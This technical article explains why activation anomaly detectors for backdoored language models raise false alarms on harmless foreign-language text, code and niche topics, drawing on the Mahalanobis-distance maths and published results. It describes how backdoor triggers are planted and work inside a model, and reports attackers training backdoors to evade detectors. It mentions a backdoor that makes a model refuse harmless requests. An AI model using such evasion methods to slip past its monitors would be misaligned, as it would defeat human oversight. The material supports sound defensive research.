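# Why activation anomaly detectors flag harmless foreign-language text, source code and specialist topics

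## What activation anomaly detectors look for and what counts as a false alarm

An activation anomaly detector compares the numbers a language model computes while processing an input, called activations, with those the same model computed for a collection of trusted inputs. It raises an alarm when the two differ too much. Researchers propose such detectors mainly as a defence against backdoors, which are behaviours that somebody has trained into a model and that appear only when a particular trigger is present.

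Many harmless inputs also look different from the trusted collection. A question in Swahili or a page of program code can set off the alarm just because the collection contained no Swahili or code.

### Activations, and a backdoor that does no harm

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The tokens pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds to a vector, or list of numbers, at every position in the text. These vectors are the activations. Gaperon-8B, an English-French model with about eight billion parameters, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per vector, so it produces about 131,000 numbers for each position. Many detectors read only the last position, because only that position has access to the whole text.

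Gaperon-8B also contains a deliberate backdoor. In *Gaperon*, Godey and colleagues (2025) explain that they spread 25,600 doctored passages through the training text, each switching from English to French after a certain three-word Latin phrase. The trained model makes the same switch more than 98% of the time when the phrase appears, and continues in English when it doesn't. Language switches make good test cases because they are harmless and success is easy to measure. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) uses a switch from English to German.

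*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traces what the Latin phrase does inside the model. Between layers 3 and 7, the attention mechanism (which moves information from one position to another) gathers the phrase's nine tokens into a signal at the last position. The signal travels through the middle layers, and the final layer converts it into French. Five of the six possible orders of the three words work at least 96% of the time. The same arrangement would be an attack if the phrase made the model switch to insecure code instead of French.

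### Why nobody can try every trigger

Open-weight models have public parameters that anyone can download, and many are copies that a third party has modified. Users can run these models and inspect every parameter, but they usually don't know what went into the training. Testing with ordinary prompts does little to reveal a backdoor, because a backdoored model responds to them normally.

Guessing the trigger is hopeless as well. The main model in Khilar (2026), *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, which allows about 10<sup>14</sup> three-token phrases and more than 10<sup>42</sup> phrases as long as Gaperon's. A trigger also doesn't have to be a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examines a backdoor triggered by text that shows an obsessive interest in a fictional franchise. Of 512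 samples drawn from the model to see whether the theme would appear, only one touched on it, and that sample would not have activated the backdoor.

More sophisticated searches find triggers better than guessing does. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that works because backdoored models tend to reproduce fragments of the data used to poison them and often respond to part of a trigger as well as to the whole. It works best when the trigger produces one fixed response, and Microsoft recommends it as one component among several. Khilar's own method looks for tokens to which the modified weights have become unusually sensitive. It identified a correct trigger token in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, but an attacker who trained against the method reduced its success rate to zero without weakening the backdoor.

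Both methods audit a model before it is used, whereas screening checks each input while the model runs. Wen, Salem and colleagues (2026) point out in *SpecGuard* that an audit covers one version of a model at one moment, and often forces the operator to either trust or discard the whole model. Screening can block one suspicious query and let the rest through. An attacker must also eventually send the trigger to use the backdoor, which gives screening a chance to catch it.

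Theory gives that advantage some support. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, define screening as a game:

1. The attacker picks a function *f* and a distribution of inputs, and then receives a randomly drawn trigger *x\**.
2. The attacker builds a second function *f\** that differs from *f* at the trigger, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall.
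3. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f\** with the trigger, and must work out which.

They chose this game because earlier work had shown that undetectable backdoors exist when the defender must judge a model without a particular input. Screening a given input is easier. A defender with unlimited computing power wins almost every time if ε is small enough relative to the complexity of the functions involved. But under certain cryptographic assumptions, no efficient detection strategy works for a class as broad as all circuits of reasonable size, so screening can still be infeasible in the worst case for a defender with realistic computing power.

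### Where the idea came from

Paul Christiano, then at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), set out the general idea in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, posted to the AI Alignment Forum in November 2022. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of extracting the information about the world that a model has inferred internally.

The running example is a model that predicts what the cameras in a vault containing a diamond will show. Normally the cameras show a diamond because the diamond is there. If a thief tampers with the cameras, the model may predict the same picture for a different reason. Christiano proposed characterising the normal reason on trusted cases and flagging any new case where the model produces the same output for a different reason. Backdoors were the first suggested test problem because a backdoored model has two clearly different mechanisms behind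 its outputs, and the experimenter knows which one produced each output.

Activation anomaly detectors are meant to flag inputs that a model processes in an unusual way, whether or not the inputs themselves are unusual. Christiano says that a model might behave normally even on outliers. A detector that worked as intended would not flag a Swahili question if the model processed it in its usual way.

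In practice, most detectors rely on a cruder measure, the distance between the activations and their usual values. One reason is that more refined methods have not clearly performed better. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* reported that its new methods, which estimate how internal components affect the output, did not consistently beat baselines that use only activations. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, then tested a wide range of detectors on models trained to answer correctly when the prompt contained one set of names and to follow a faulty rule when it contained another. Some detectors did well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks.

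### Distance detectors and probes

A detector learns what normal activations look like from a set of trusted inputs, called its reference set. A distance-based detector measures how far a new input's activations are from those of the reference set. Many use the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the new activations are from the reference average, giving less weight to directions in which the reference activations vary more.

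Min, Pham and Sun (2026) describe a typical design in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*. They run 200 clean examples through the model and record how the activations at the last position change from each layer to the next. They combine those changes into one score per input and set the alarm threshold so that about 10% of clean inputs should exceed it. If a new input exceeds the threshold, the system returns a safe stock message before the model generates any text. The method doesn't require knowing what the trigger is or whether the model has one.

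A probe, by contrast, is a small classifier trained on activations to recognise only one chosen property. Kulumba and colleagues trained probes to tell French from English on 30 pairs of sentences. The probes identified ordinary French correctly at every layer. But they classified text containing the Latin trigger as English through much of the middle and later layers, even though the signal that would soon produce French was already present. A distance detector might catch such a signal because nobody has to specify the property in advance, but for the same reason it cannot tell a harmless anomaly from a dangerous one.

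Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) draw a similar contrast in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, between asking "is this safe?" and asking "is this something I've seen before?" Their safety classifiers are whole fine-tuned models, much larger than a probe, but like a probe, they learn a chosen property from labelled examples.

### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

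A detector's output is a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which a score counts as an alarm. Feng and colleagues use a common rule: set the threshold so that only 1% of harmless inputs resembling the training data exceed it. Take an invented detector with a threshold of 8.5 and these scores:

| Inputs | Scores | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Ten harmless, similar to the reference set | 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7, 9 | 1 of 10 |
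| Four containing a trigger | 6.5, 8, 10, 12 | 2 of 4 |
| Five harmless, in a language the reference set lacks | 9.5, 10.5, 11, 11.5, 13 | 5 of 5 |

The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that set off the alarm, which is 10% for the familiar inputs. Recall is the share of bad inputs that set it off, which is 50% here. Both depend on the threshold, so researchers often also report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad input scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect. The first two rows give 40 such pairs, and the bad input scores higher in 37 of them, so the AUROC is 0.925.

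The detector performs respectably on the first two rows, but on the unfamiliar language in the third row its false positive rate is 100%. Triggered inputs score higher than the harmless ones in only 5 of 20 pairs, an AUROC of 0.25, so the detector usually ranks these harmless messages as more suspicious than attacks. Raising the threshold to 13.5 stops the false alarms but lets all four triggers through.

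A false positive rate means little unless we know which harmless inputs it was measured on. Even if the rate stays the same in real use, it can produce many false alarms. A service that receives a million harmless messages a day and flags 1% of them has 10,000 false alarms to deal with.

### Harmless but unfamiliar

A benign distribution shift is a difference between the reference set and the harmless inputs that a detector meets in use. Several kinds recur:

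- Low-resource languages, for which little text exists to train a model on.
- Mixed scripts, as when a writer moves between Arabic and Latin letters within a message.
- Source code, whose punctuation, indentation and invented names look little like conversation.
- Rare technical subjects, which may be in plain English but rely on vocabulary and notation that most text never uses.
- Long contexts, where a conversation or document runs far beyond the length of anything in the reference set.

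"Benign" describes the whole exchange, so an alarm about a Swahili request for help with a cyberattack is hardly a false alarm, even though the language is unfamiliar.

Such gaps arise easily because a set of 200 examples, the size Min and colleagues use, cannot include even one sentence from each of the world's several thousand languages. Gaps can also be less visible than a change of language. Johnston and colleagues deliberately created one by training their detectors on the easiest quarter of the questions and testing them on the hardest quarter, where a correct answer should still have counted as normal.

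### Three premises

The case for anomaly screening rests on three premises:

1. A trigger changes the computation.
2. The changed computation falls outside the reference set.
3. Harmless inputs fall inside it.

Premise 1 is the safest. If the same model gives a different kind of answer when a phrase is present, its internal computation must differ too, and researchers can often identify the difference. *LLM Forensics* (2026) applied sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into more interpretable features, to models with language-switching triggers. The features separated triggered prompts from the controls almost perfectly. Microsoft found that trigger tokens draw a backdoored model's attention almost regardless of the rest of the prompt.

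Premise 2 is a claim about a particular detector and reference set, and it holds for many backdoors that aren't designed to evade detection. In the tests by Min and colleagues, the detector missed on average fewer than 1% of triggered inputs on two of the four models. But Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, note that activation-based methods all assume that abnormal mechanisms leave detectable patterns in the activations, and that attackers can deliberately imitate normal ones.

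The false alarms on foreign languages, code and specialist subjects are failures of premise 3. Min and colleagues aimed for a false alarm rate of 10% and got between 12% and 16% on clean inputs, even without a change of language. One of the detectors that Feng and colleagues tested flagged 98.4% of harmless Swahili conversations. Christiano anticipated a version of this problem. Suppose the trusted cases contain no attempted robberies, and the AI guarding the vault then foils one with a clever defence. The diamond is safe, but for a new reason, so the detector may flag the defence just as it would flag a tampered camera.

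The obvious way to reduce these false alarms is to widen what counts as normal, by adding the missing material to the reference set or raising the threshold for it. This makes premise 2 less likely to hold, because triggered computation could then fall within the wider normal range. For example, a detector for Gaperon-8B with an English-only reference set might well flag ordinary French prompts, and adding French text should stop these false alarms. But Kulumba and colleagues found that the model's final layer processes the trigger's signal and natural French in the same way. A detector that reads that layer and has learned to accept French there may therefore miss the backdoor too.

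## How distance-based detectors score an input

The Mahalanobis distance, which P. C. Mahalanobis published in 1936, treats the reference activations as a cloud of points and adjusts for the cloud's shape. Its formula explains many false alarms on unfamiliar languages and some failures to detect triggers.

### From activations to an alarm

A basic detector works in four steps:

1. Run the reference inputs through the model and save one activation vector for each, from a chosen layer and token position.
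2. Compute the average of these vectors, μ, and their covariance matrix, Σ. The matrix records how much each number in the vector varies across the reference set and how closely each pair of numbers rises and falls together.
3. Give each new activation vector x the score D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).
4. Raise an alarm if the score exceeds the chosen threshold.

Step 2 amounts to fitting a Gaussian, the many-dimensional version of the bell curve. *How is BERT surprised?* (2021) shows that the squared distance equals twice the negative log-likelihood under that Gaussian, apart from a constant. A high score therefore means that the input would be improbable if the Gaussian accurately described normal activations.

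Feng and colleagues fit their Gaussian to the final hidden layer of a safety classifier, using safe conversations, and report typical distances of 50 to 100. The size of these distances mostly reflects the number of dimensions. For Gaussian data, the average squared distance equals the number of dimensions, so an ordinary vector of 4,096 numbers scores about 64. A score is therefore meaningful only when compared with the scores of harmless inputs.

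The vector can consist of probe outputs instead of raw activations. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained a probe on every layer, joined the probes' outputs into one short vector per question, and fitted a Gaussian to easy questions that the model answered truthfully. On hard questions, the distance separated untruthful contexts from truthful ones with an AUROC of 0.95. They reported AUROC partly to avoid choosing a threshold, which a detector would need in practice. They warn that choosing one may be difficult when the reference set contains only easy questions but hard ones should also count as normal.

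### Whitening

Any covariance matrix has a set of perpendicular directions along which the reference activations vary without correlation. If a₁ is how far the new input lies from the average along the first of these directions, and λ₁ is the reference variance along it, the score becomes a simple sum:

D² = a₁²/λ₁ + a₂²/λ₂ + … + a_d²/λ_d

Dividing by the variances has the same effect as whitening, which stretches or squeezes the cloud until it is equally wide in every direction. *ReMaD* (2026), a paper on adapting detectors to new domains, notes that the Mahalanobis distance is the ordinary distance after whitening.

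Suppose that there are only two directions, with reference variances of 100 and 0.01. For Gaussian data, 99% of reference inputs have a squared distance below 9.21, so we can use that as the threshold. Now compare two inputs that would otherwise sit exactly at the average:

| Input | Movement | Ordinary distance | Squared Mahalanobis distance | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless change of language | 1 unit along the narrow direction | 1 | 1²/0.01 = 100 | Yes |
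| Trigger | 10 units along the wide direction | 10 | 10²/100 = 1 | No |

The language change moves the activation ten standard deviations and the trigger moves it one. Because the score squares these distances, the language change scores a hundred times as high, even though the trigger moves the activation ten times as far in absolute terms. The detector flags a movement of about 0.3 units in the narrow direction, compared with 30 in the wide one.

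A trigger that moved the activation 1 unit along the narrow direction would also score 100, the same as the language change.

Magnifying narrow directions is still useful because anomalies often show up there. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) split a classifier's 512 feature directions into the nine widest, which held about 70% of the variance, and the other 503. A distance that used only the 503 narrower directions performed as well as the full one. Min and colleagues say that the clearest signs of misbehaviour in language models appear in dimensions that barely vary on clean inputs.

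But this isn't always so. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, tested a detector that switches off parts of a model's attention mechanism and applies a Mahalanobis distance to the resulting changes. Across 19 settings, a classifier with access to labels could detect the anomaly from those changes with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector fitted only to normal data matched it. For example, with scientific documents as the unfamiliar class, the labelled classifier reached 0.959 and the distance detector 0.818. Balachandran attributes the gap to whitening, which gives less weight to high-variance directions, where most of the signal lies.

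Whitening also magnifies any noise in the narrow directions. *ReMaD* therefore leaves the noisy directions out of the distance. That would remove the false alarm in the two-direction example, but if the 2020 result carries over to language models, it would also discard much of the information that makes the distance useful. The defender has to decide whether to leave these directions out without knowing where a trigger will move the activations.

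### Why an English-only reference set is sensitive to language

English conversations vary in subject, tone and length, but they are all in English. This matters because models seem to encode language in a fairly small part of the activation space:

- *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) uses a method that treats language as a stable offset between average activations. The averages for its eleven languages can differ in at most ten directions.
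- *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) finds that models establish a representation of the input's language in very early layers and preserve it through the rest of the stack.
- *Language Lives in Sparse Dimensions* (2025) looks for the individual numbers in the vector that differ most between languages and treats a small set of them as language-specific.

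If English adds roughly the same offset to every English input, that offset becomes part of μ and contributes almost nothing to the variance. The remaining variance along the language directions comes from other properties of English text that use the same directions. A Swahili input has a different offset, and the formula divides its difference from μ by a small number.

This is an inference from the geometry, because these papers did not set out to measure how much English text varies along language directions. It fits the false alarms on Swahili that Feng and colleagues measured. The same reasoning applies to any other property that all the reference inputs share, such as being prose.

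Feng and colleagues also plotted the activations of a 32-billion-parameter classifier and found that conversations similar to the training data lay mostly along a single line running from safe to unsafe. Adding the Mahalanobis distance to the classifier helped most, in relative terms, with failures far from the line, such as insecure code and deception about software tools. It helped less with extreme flattery and controlling behaviour, which lay along the line. Those harmful responses moved the activations in a direction in which normal conversations already varied.

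### Too few examples

A covariance matrix for vectors of 4,096 numbers has about 8.4 million separate entries, and many reference sets have far fewer examples than that. A set of 200 examples can vary in at most 199 directions. In the other 3,897 directions, the estimated variance is zero, so the formula would have to divide by zero.

A common workaround, the pseudoinverse, makes the score computable by leaving out of the sum any direction along which the reference set does not vary. Movement along such a direction then adds nothing to the score, however large the movement is.

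*Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (Talur, Smirnov and Missault, 2023) measured how detection changes with the number of examples used to estimate the covariance. The detector flags requests that a chatbot wasn't built to handle, using 768-dimensional vectors from a language model. The model had only five training examples for each type of request. Estimating the covariance from 60 examples gave an AUROC of 0.85, and using about 30,000 examples for the covariance alone raised it to 0.99. Most of the improvement came by 400 examples, well below the 768 dimensions.

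They also tested two remedies that don't require more data. The first is shrinkage, which mixes the estimated matrix with a much simpler one:

Σ_shrunk = (1 − α) Σ + α v I

Here v is the average variance over all dimensions, I is the identity matrix, and α is a number between 0 and 1. Every direction now has a variance of at least αv, so the detector never divides by zero. The Ledoit–Wolf method chooses α from the data to minimise the expected squared error of the estimate. The second remedy is a diagonal covariance, which keeps the variance of each number in the vector and sets all correlations to zero.

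In the most extreme test, with 15 examples in total, either remedy raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.95. With 1,500 examples, the uncorrected estimate and both remedies scored about 0.96.

However, the remedies also change which inputs set off an alarm. Applying shrinkage to the two-direction example with α = 0.1, the value Talur and colleagues used, changes the variances to about 95 and 5. The harmless language change now scores 0.2 instead of 100, so the false alarm disappears. But a trigger that moved the activation 1 unit in the same direction would also score 0.2, and would have to move the activation nearly 7 units to be caught.

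A diagonal covariance, which ignores correlations, can have an even larger effect. Suppose the narrow direction is the difference between two numbers that normally rise and fall together. Each number has a variance of about 50, and their difference varies little only because they are correlated. A detector that ignores correlations gives the language change a score of 0.02. If the language change instead shifts a few individual numbers that barely vary in English, ignoring correlations has little effect on the score and the false alarm remains.

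So two detectors with the same reference set and the same nominal threshold can disagree completely about a harmless input. Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage doesn't resolve this, because it is designed to estimate the covariance matrix accurately, not to separate triggers from harmless but unfamiliar inputs.

### When normal inputs form several clusters

The formula also assumes that normal activations form a single cloud. If they form several, one Gaussian has to cover all of them and the empty space between them.

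A one-dimensional example shows the effect. Suppose half the reference set is English, centred on 0, and half is French, centred on 1, each with a variance of 0.01. The combined average is 0.5 and the combined variance is 0.26. A typical English or French input then has a squared distance of about 1, but an input at 0.5, where there are no normal examples, scores 0, the most normal score possible. With English alone as the reference, it would have scored 25.

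In *RAINPROOF*, Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo (2022) made a two-dimensional plot of activations from the encoder of translation models, the part that reads the source sentence. The activations formed several clusters for both normal and unfamiliar data. In text classification, researchers often avoid the problem by fitting one Gaussian per class, but translation has no obvious classes to use.

The Mahalanobis distance still worked fairly well in their tests. It detected unfamiliar languages, such as Catalan sent to a Spanish-to-English model, with an average AUROC of 0.92, and unfamiliar domains, such as medical and parliamentary texts, with an average of 0.78. The best of their own detectors, which use the model's output probabilities instead of its activations, reached 0.95 on languages and 0.86 on domains.

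They also checked whether the flagged sentences were ones that the model translated badly, which most studies of detectors don't do. They used BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with a human translation, and set the threshold so that the detector removed 20% of normal sentences:

| Unfamiliar inputs | BLEU on normal inputs | BLEU on unfamiliar inputs | Unfamiliar inputs flagged by the Mahalanobis distance |
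|---|---|---|---|
| Other languages | 60.5 | 18.3 | 60% |
| Other domains | 46.9 | 43.3 | 63% |

The models failed on the unfamiliar languages, so flagging those inputs made sense. They translated the unfamiliar domains almost as well as normal text, but the detector flagged those domains about as often as the unfamiliar languages. On average, the models translated the unflagged sentences from these domains no better than the full set. The detector measured how unfamiliar an input was, which for these domains had little to do with how well the models translated it.

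These were small, specialised translation models, and a current general-purpose model would handle Catalan easily. But the clusters also appear in more recent models. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) tested Llama 3.2 1B, a small general-purpose model, on the same European Parliament sentences in three languages. The activations formed a clear cluster for each language, both halfway through the model and at its last layer.

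The clusters probably differ in shape as well as position. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) finds that in the first and last few layers, each language's activations lie mostly within their own relatively low-dimensional space. A single shared covariance therefore describes any one language poorly. *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that mixtures of several Gaussians have an advantage when covariances differ between clusters or a cluster has few examples for its number of dimensions. The same reasoning supports computing separate statistics for each language or domain.

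### Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting

Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting, the detector of Min and colleagues, shows how these pieces fit together in a working system. It processes an input as follows:

1. At the last token position, subtract each layer's activations from those of the next layer. The result, δ, is the change that one layer makes.
2. Score each δ with a diagonal Mahalanobis distance: subtract the average δ for that layer on the 200 clean examples, divide each number by its standard deviation, and take the length of the resulting vector.
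3. Put the layers on a common scale by subtracting each layer's average score on the clean examples and dividing by the standard deviation of those scores. The input now has one number per layer.
4. Compute a second Mahalanobis distance on this short list, using a full covariance matrix with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage. This gives the final score.
5. Block the input if the final score exceeds the threshold.

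This avoids most of the estimation problem. The tested models have between 28 and 48 layers, so the only full covariance matrix has at most 48 dimensions, and 200 examples are enough to estimate it with some shrinkage. Because of step 4, moderate deviations in several layers can also together trigger an alarm, even if no single layer stands out.

The threshold comes from a leave-one-out procedure. Examples used to fit a detector tend to score lower than new ones, so a threshold based directly on their scores would be too strict. The procedure therefore removes one clean example, refits step 4 on the other 199, scores the removed example, and repeats this for all 200. The threshold is the score that 10% of these held-out examples exceed.

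Min and colleagues tested the method on 56 backdoored models, combining four base models, seven types of trigger and two kinds of attack. One attack made the model insult the user, and the other made it refuse harmless requests. The triggers ranged from a single nonsense word to a rewrite of the whole prompt in archaic English. Without a defence, nearly all the attacks succeeded.

| Base model | Attacks that still succeeded | Same, including the excluded backdoor | Clean inputs blocked |
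|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.7% | none excluded | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9% | none excluded | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.3% | 6.8% | 15.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 4.2% | 9.4% | 12.5% |

The headline averages leave out one backdoor on each of two models, where about 77% of attacks got through. Min and colleagues excluded these cases because the two models also misbehaved on clean inputs, which breaks the assumption that the backdoor stays dormant on such inputs. The exclusion is fair for judging the method on hidden backdoors, but a defender wouldn't know in advance which kind of model they had. Even with these cases excluded, 30% of attacks succeeded for one of the refusal backdoors on Llama.

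These are strong results for a method that needs no examples of attacks, but it is less clear how much of the detection is due to the backdoors. The clean prompts were ordinary instructions, so a detector would probably have scored a prompt in archaic English as unusual even on a model with no backdoor.

The average false positive rate was above the 10% target on all four base models, and the highest rate for any single model was 20.5%. Min and colleagues attribute the excess to random variation in a sample of only 200. But random errors should fall on both sides of the target, and only two of the 56 models had a rate below 10%. If the tests shared the same clean examples, one unlucky sample could explain the pattern. Another possible cause is that the leave-one-out procedure refits only step 4. The averages and standard deviations in steps 2 and 3 still include the example being treated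 as new, which makes it look slightly more normal than a new input would.

The clean test inputs resembled the calibration examples, and the method depends on that resemblance, because calibration on a general set of instructions did not transfer to email or questions about code. The backdoor tests did not include a harmless change of language. Subtracting adjacent layers cancels anything that passes through a layer unchanged, which might remove part of a language offset. But if the distances between languages shift from layer to layer, as *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* reports, some of the offset should remain.

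Using every layer was important. A simpler version that read only the third-from-last layer did slightly better on Gemma, where backdoors show up in late layers, but on Qwen2.5-7B it missed 14.2% of attacks, compared with 0.9% for the full version. The full version was also harder to evade. Min and colleagues trained three backdoors on Llama with a penalty for scoring high on the detector. With a medium penalty, the single-layer version missed between 35% and 98.5% of attacks, compared with 0% to 15.5% for the full version. But with the strongest penalty, the full version missed 76.5% of attacks from one of the three backdoors.

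### Alternatives to the Mahalanobis distance

Several other scores drop the assumption of a single Gaussian. Johnston and colleagues compared three of them with the Mahalanobis distance:

- The local outlier factor compares how densely the reference examples are packed around the new input with how densely they are packed around its nearest neighbours. It has no trouble with several clusters, because it only looks at the neighbourhood.
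- A normalising flow is a neural network that learns a reversible transformation from activations to a simple distribution. The detector then flags inputs that have a low probability under the learned distribution.
- A count of unseen features uses a sparse autoencoder. The score is the number of its features that are active on the new input but never were on the reference set.

On Llama 3.1 8B, the average AUROC was 0.76 for the local outlier factor, 0.74 for both the Mahalanobis distance and the feature count, and 0.58 for the normalising flow. The scores also tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks and layers. Results for the Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with those for the local outlier factor and at 0.99 with those for the feature count. Johnston and colleagues suggest that most activation-based detectors draw the same distinctions.

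Changing the score is unlikely to do much to reduce false alarms on unfamiliar languages. A Swahili input has no close neighbours in an English reference set, and it probably activates features that English text never activates.

Relative Mahalanobis distance is meant to discount harmless novelty more directly. It subtracts the distance to a second, broader Gaussian, so that whatever is unusual under both largely cancels out. According to Balachandran, its inventors proposed it because the ordinary distance does poorly on inputs that differ only slightly from the training data. Johnston and colleagues tried a simplified version in preliminary experiments and dropped it because it performed worse than the ordinary distance. They were testing it on faulty reasoning, though, so their result is little evidence of how well the method would handle a change of language.

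## Non-English text and mixed scripts

The geometry suggests that a detector with an English-only reference set will often flag other languages. To measure how often, Feng and colleagues built MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), a benchmark that tests safety monitors on kinds of conversation missing from the monitors' training data. One of its test sets consists of harmless Swahili conversations. Tests like this are uncommon, and Darrin and colleagues noted in 2022 that earlier work on detecting unfamiliar input to language models had concentrated on English.

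### How MOOD works

Off-the-shelf safety classifiers have learned from huge collections of known failures, so it is hard to find a failure that is new to them. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own monitors on a deliberately narrow dataset. They took prompts from a public collection of conversations with AI assistants, had a language model write responses with varying degrees of harmful intent, and used a second model to grade the results. This gave 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe.

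They used all of these to train a guard model, a language model fine-tuned to estimate the probability that a conversation is unsafe. The Mahalanobis detector's reference set contains only the safe ones. The main test sets are:

- 2,160 safe and 784 unsafe conversations of the same kind as the training data
- seven sets of failures that the training data lacked, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) and extreme flattery
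- 500 safe conversations, machine-translated into Swahili.

The 1% threshold was set on the 2,160 familiar safe conversations, so every monitor has the same false positive rate on familiar input. The Swahili conversations are translations of familiar safe ones, so the language changes while the content stays roughly the same.

### Results for Gemma 2 9B

The Swahili test used monitors based on Gemma 2 9B, a model with about nine billion parameters:

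| Monitor | Average recall on unsafe conversations | Harmless Swahili flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Guard model alone | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| Guard model + perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| Guard model + Mahalanobis distance | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| Guard model + both | 45.7% | 97.8% |
| Guard model + stated uncertainty | 41.2% | 1.1% |

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts the text. The model used here was fine-tuned on the safe conversations. Stated uncertainty came from asking an instruction-tuned model how certain it was that the conversation was acceptable.

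Adding the Mahalanobis distance raised average recall by six percentage points. That average includes the familiar unsafe conversations, of which the guard model alone caught 90.8%. On the seven unfamiliar sets, average recall rose from 31.3% to 38.1%, with the largest gain on jailbreaks, from 46.3% to 64.7%. Recall also rose for the other five base models tested, by between 2.6 and 7.6 points. But on Gemma 2 9B, perplexity achieved most of the gain with about a ninth of the false alarms on Swahili.

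The way the two scores are added together helps to explain the 98.4%. The combined score is

S_combined = S_guard + λ S_distance

where λ is the largest weight that doesn't reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations. Take an invented case with λ = 0.1 and an alarm threshold of 4. A safe English conversation with a guard score of −5 and a distance of 60 gets −5 + 6 = 1, so there is no alarm. A Swahili translation with the same guard score but a distance of 120 gets −5 + 12 = 7 and sets off the alarm, even though the guard model is just as confident that the conversation is safe.

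The rule for choosing λ uses no harmless unfamiliar input, so nothing in it prevents false alarms on such input. Feng and colleagues deliberately excluded all unfamiliar data from this choice to keep their test sets unseen. This makes sense for a benchmark, but the operator of a real service could also limit the false alarms on each language its users write in. Feng and colleagues argue that developers can easily fix such false alarms once they know about them, and adding just 20 Swahili conversations to the reference set reduced the false alarm rate to 7.6%.

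### False alarms in mixed traffic

Suppose that 2% of a service's harmless messages are in Swahili, and that the detector flags 98.4% of these and 1% of everything else. A million messages then produce 19,680 alarms from Swahili and 9,800 from the rest. The overall false positive rate is 2.9%, which may not look alarming, but two-thirds of the alarms come from Swahili users. The result depends heavily on how much Swahili there is:

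| Swahili share of messages | Alarms per million | Share of alarms from Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10,974 | 9% |
| 1% | 19,740 | 50% |
| 2% | 29,480 | 67% |
| 10% | 107,400 | 92% |

If the system blocks whatever it flags, Swahili speakers can hardly use the service at all.

The extra alarms also make real attacks harder to find. Suppose that 10 messages in a million contain a backdoor trigger and the detector catches nine of them. MOOD contains no backdoors, so this detection rate is an assumption. About one alarm in 1,100 is genuine when there is no Swahili traffic, but only about one in 3,300 when 2% of traffic is Swahili, so reviewers have to read three times as many harmless messages for each attack they find.

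An alarm on a Swahili message is also almost no evidence of a trigger. For other messages, the detector flags 90% of triggered inputs and 1% of harmless ones, so an alarm multiplies the odds of a trigger by 90. For Swahili, it flags 98.4% of harmless messages, so even if it caught every trigger, an alarm would multiply the odds by only about 1.02 (1/0.984).

A service could get most of the extra recall by using the guard model alone with a looser threshold. At a 2% false positive rate on familiar conversations, the guard model's average recall rises to 44.1%, nearly the same as the 44.8% with the Mahalanobis distance at a 1% rate. (An appendix gives 43.1% for the latter, so the comparison is approximate.) If the guard model still flags almost no Swahili at the looser threshold, traffic with 2% Swahili would produce about 19,600 false alarms per million instead of 29,480. Loosening the threshold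 causes fewer false alarms than using the Mahalanobis distance once Swahili exceeds about 1% of traffic.

The two monitors wouldn't catch the same failures, though. The case for adding a distance monitor is that it can catch failures the classifier confidently rates as safe, and average recall doesn't measure how useful that is.

### How far the Swahili result generalises

The 98.4% figure comes from one language, one base model and one way of reading the activations. It is also the result for the combined score, and Feng and colleagues give no results for the Mahalanobis distance alone.

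They compared six ways of computing the distance, using activations from either the guard model or the original pretrained model, and taking either the last token, the average over all tokens, or the maximum of each activation value across tokens. The guard model's last token was clearly best, and none of the other five improved recall by more than 1.8 points. They measured Swahili false alarms only for the best version. All six used the final layer, so the comparison doesn't show how other layers would perform. A detector that protects a general-purpose model would also normally read that model's own activations, not those of a classifier fine-tuned on safety data.

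Machine translation may also distort the results. One of the Swahili conversations is a knock-knock joke whose English punchline depends on "orange" sounding like "aren't". The translation keeps the banana and the orange but loses the pun. A Swahili speaker would be unlikely to write it, so some of the distance may reflect the odd text rather than the language.

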